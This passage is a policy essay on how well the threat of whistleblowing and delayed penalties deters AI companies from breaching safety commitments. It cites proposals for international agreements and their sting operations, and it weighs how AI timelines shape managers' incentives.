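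Disclosure comes too late to stop breaches that finish quickly. By the time outsiders confirm that engineers switched off monitoring, the training run is over and the company has the model, which it may already have used to help build the next one. A regulator can fine the company but cannot take back what the company learned, and a rival that held back cannot recover the lost time. An evaluator who already has access to the logs could shorten the response from two months to a few days.

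The risk of disclosure is a stronger deterrent when a breach lasts for months or happens repeatedly. A manager who wants to shorten the tests at every release needs everyone on the testing team to stay silent for years, including those who leave. He also has to ask people to take part, and anyone who refuses becomes a witness with no wrongdoing of their own to hide. Since nobody knows how often breaches are disclosed, a cautious manager might fear disclosure more than necessary, as the customers of other banks may have done in 2008.

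Proposals for international agreements rely on the risk of disclosure to deter breaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts the possibility of whistleblowing as a further deterrent to cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sting operations, in which undercover agents invite researchers to join an illegal secret project. After a few of these, a researcher who was genuinely invited might suspect a trap. The paper also suggests that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join such a project, even on a superior's orders. A chief executive could similarly tell staff that hiding a breach is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. Rivals would see the announcement, but they would have little reason to believe it until the company had punished a manager.

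Whether a delayed penalty can deter a breach depends on how soon managers expect AI to transform the world. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, in 2027. A manager who agreed would see little reason to worry about a lawsuit in 2031 and might think being first mattered more than any fine. If Naam is closer to the truth, the same company will still be selling software in 2031 to customers, investors and regulators who remember what it did.
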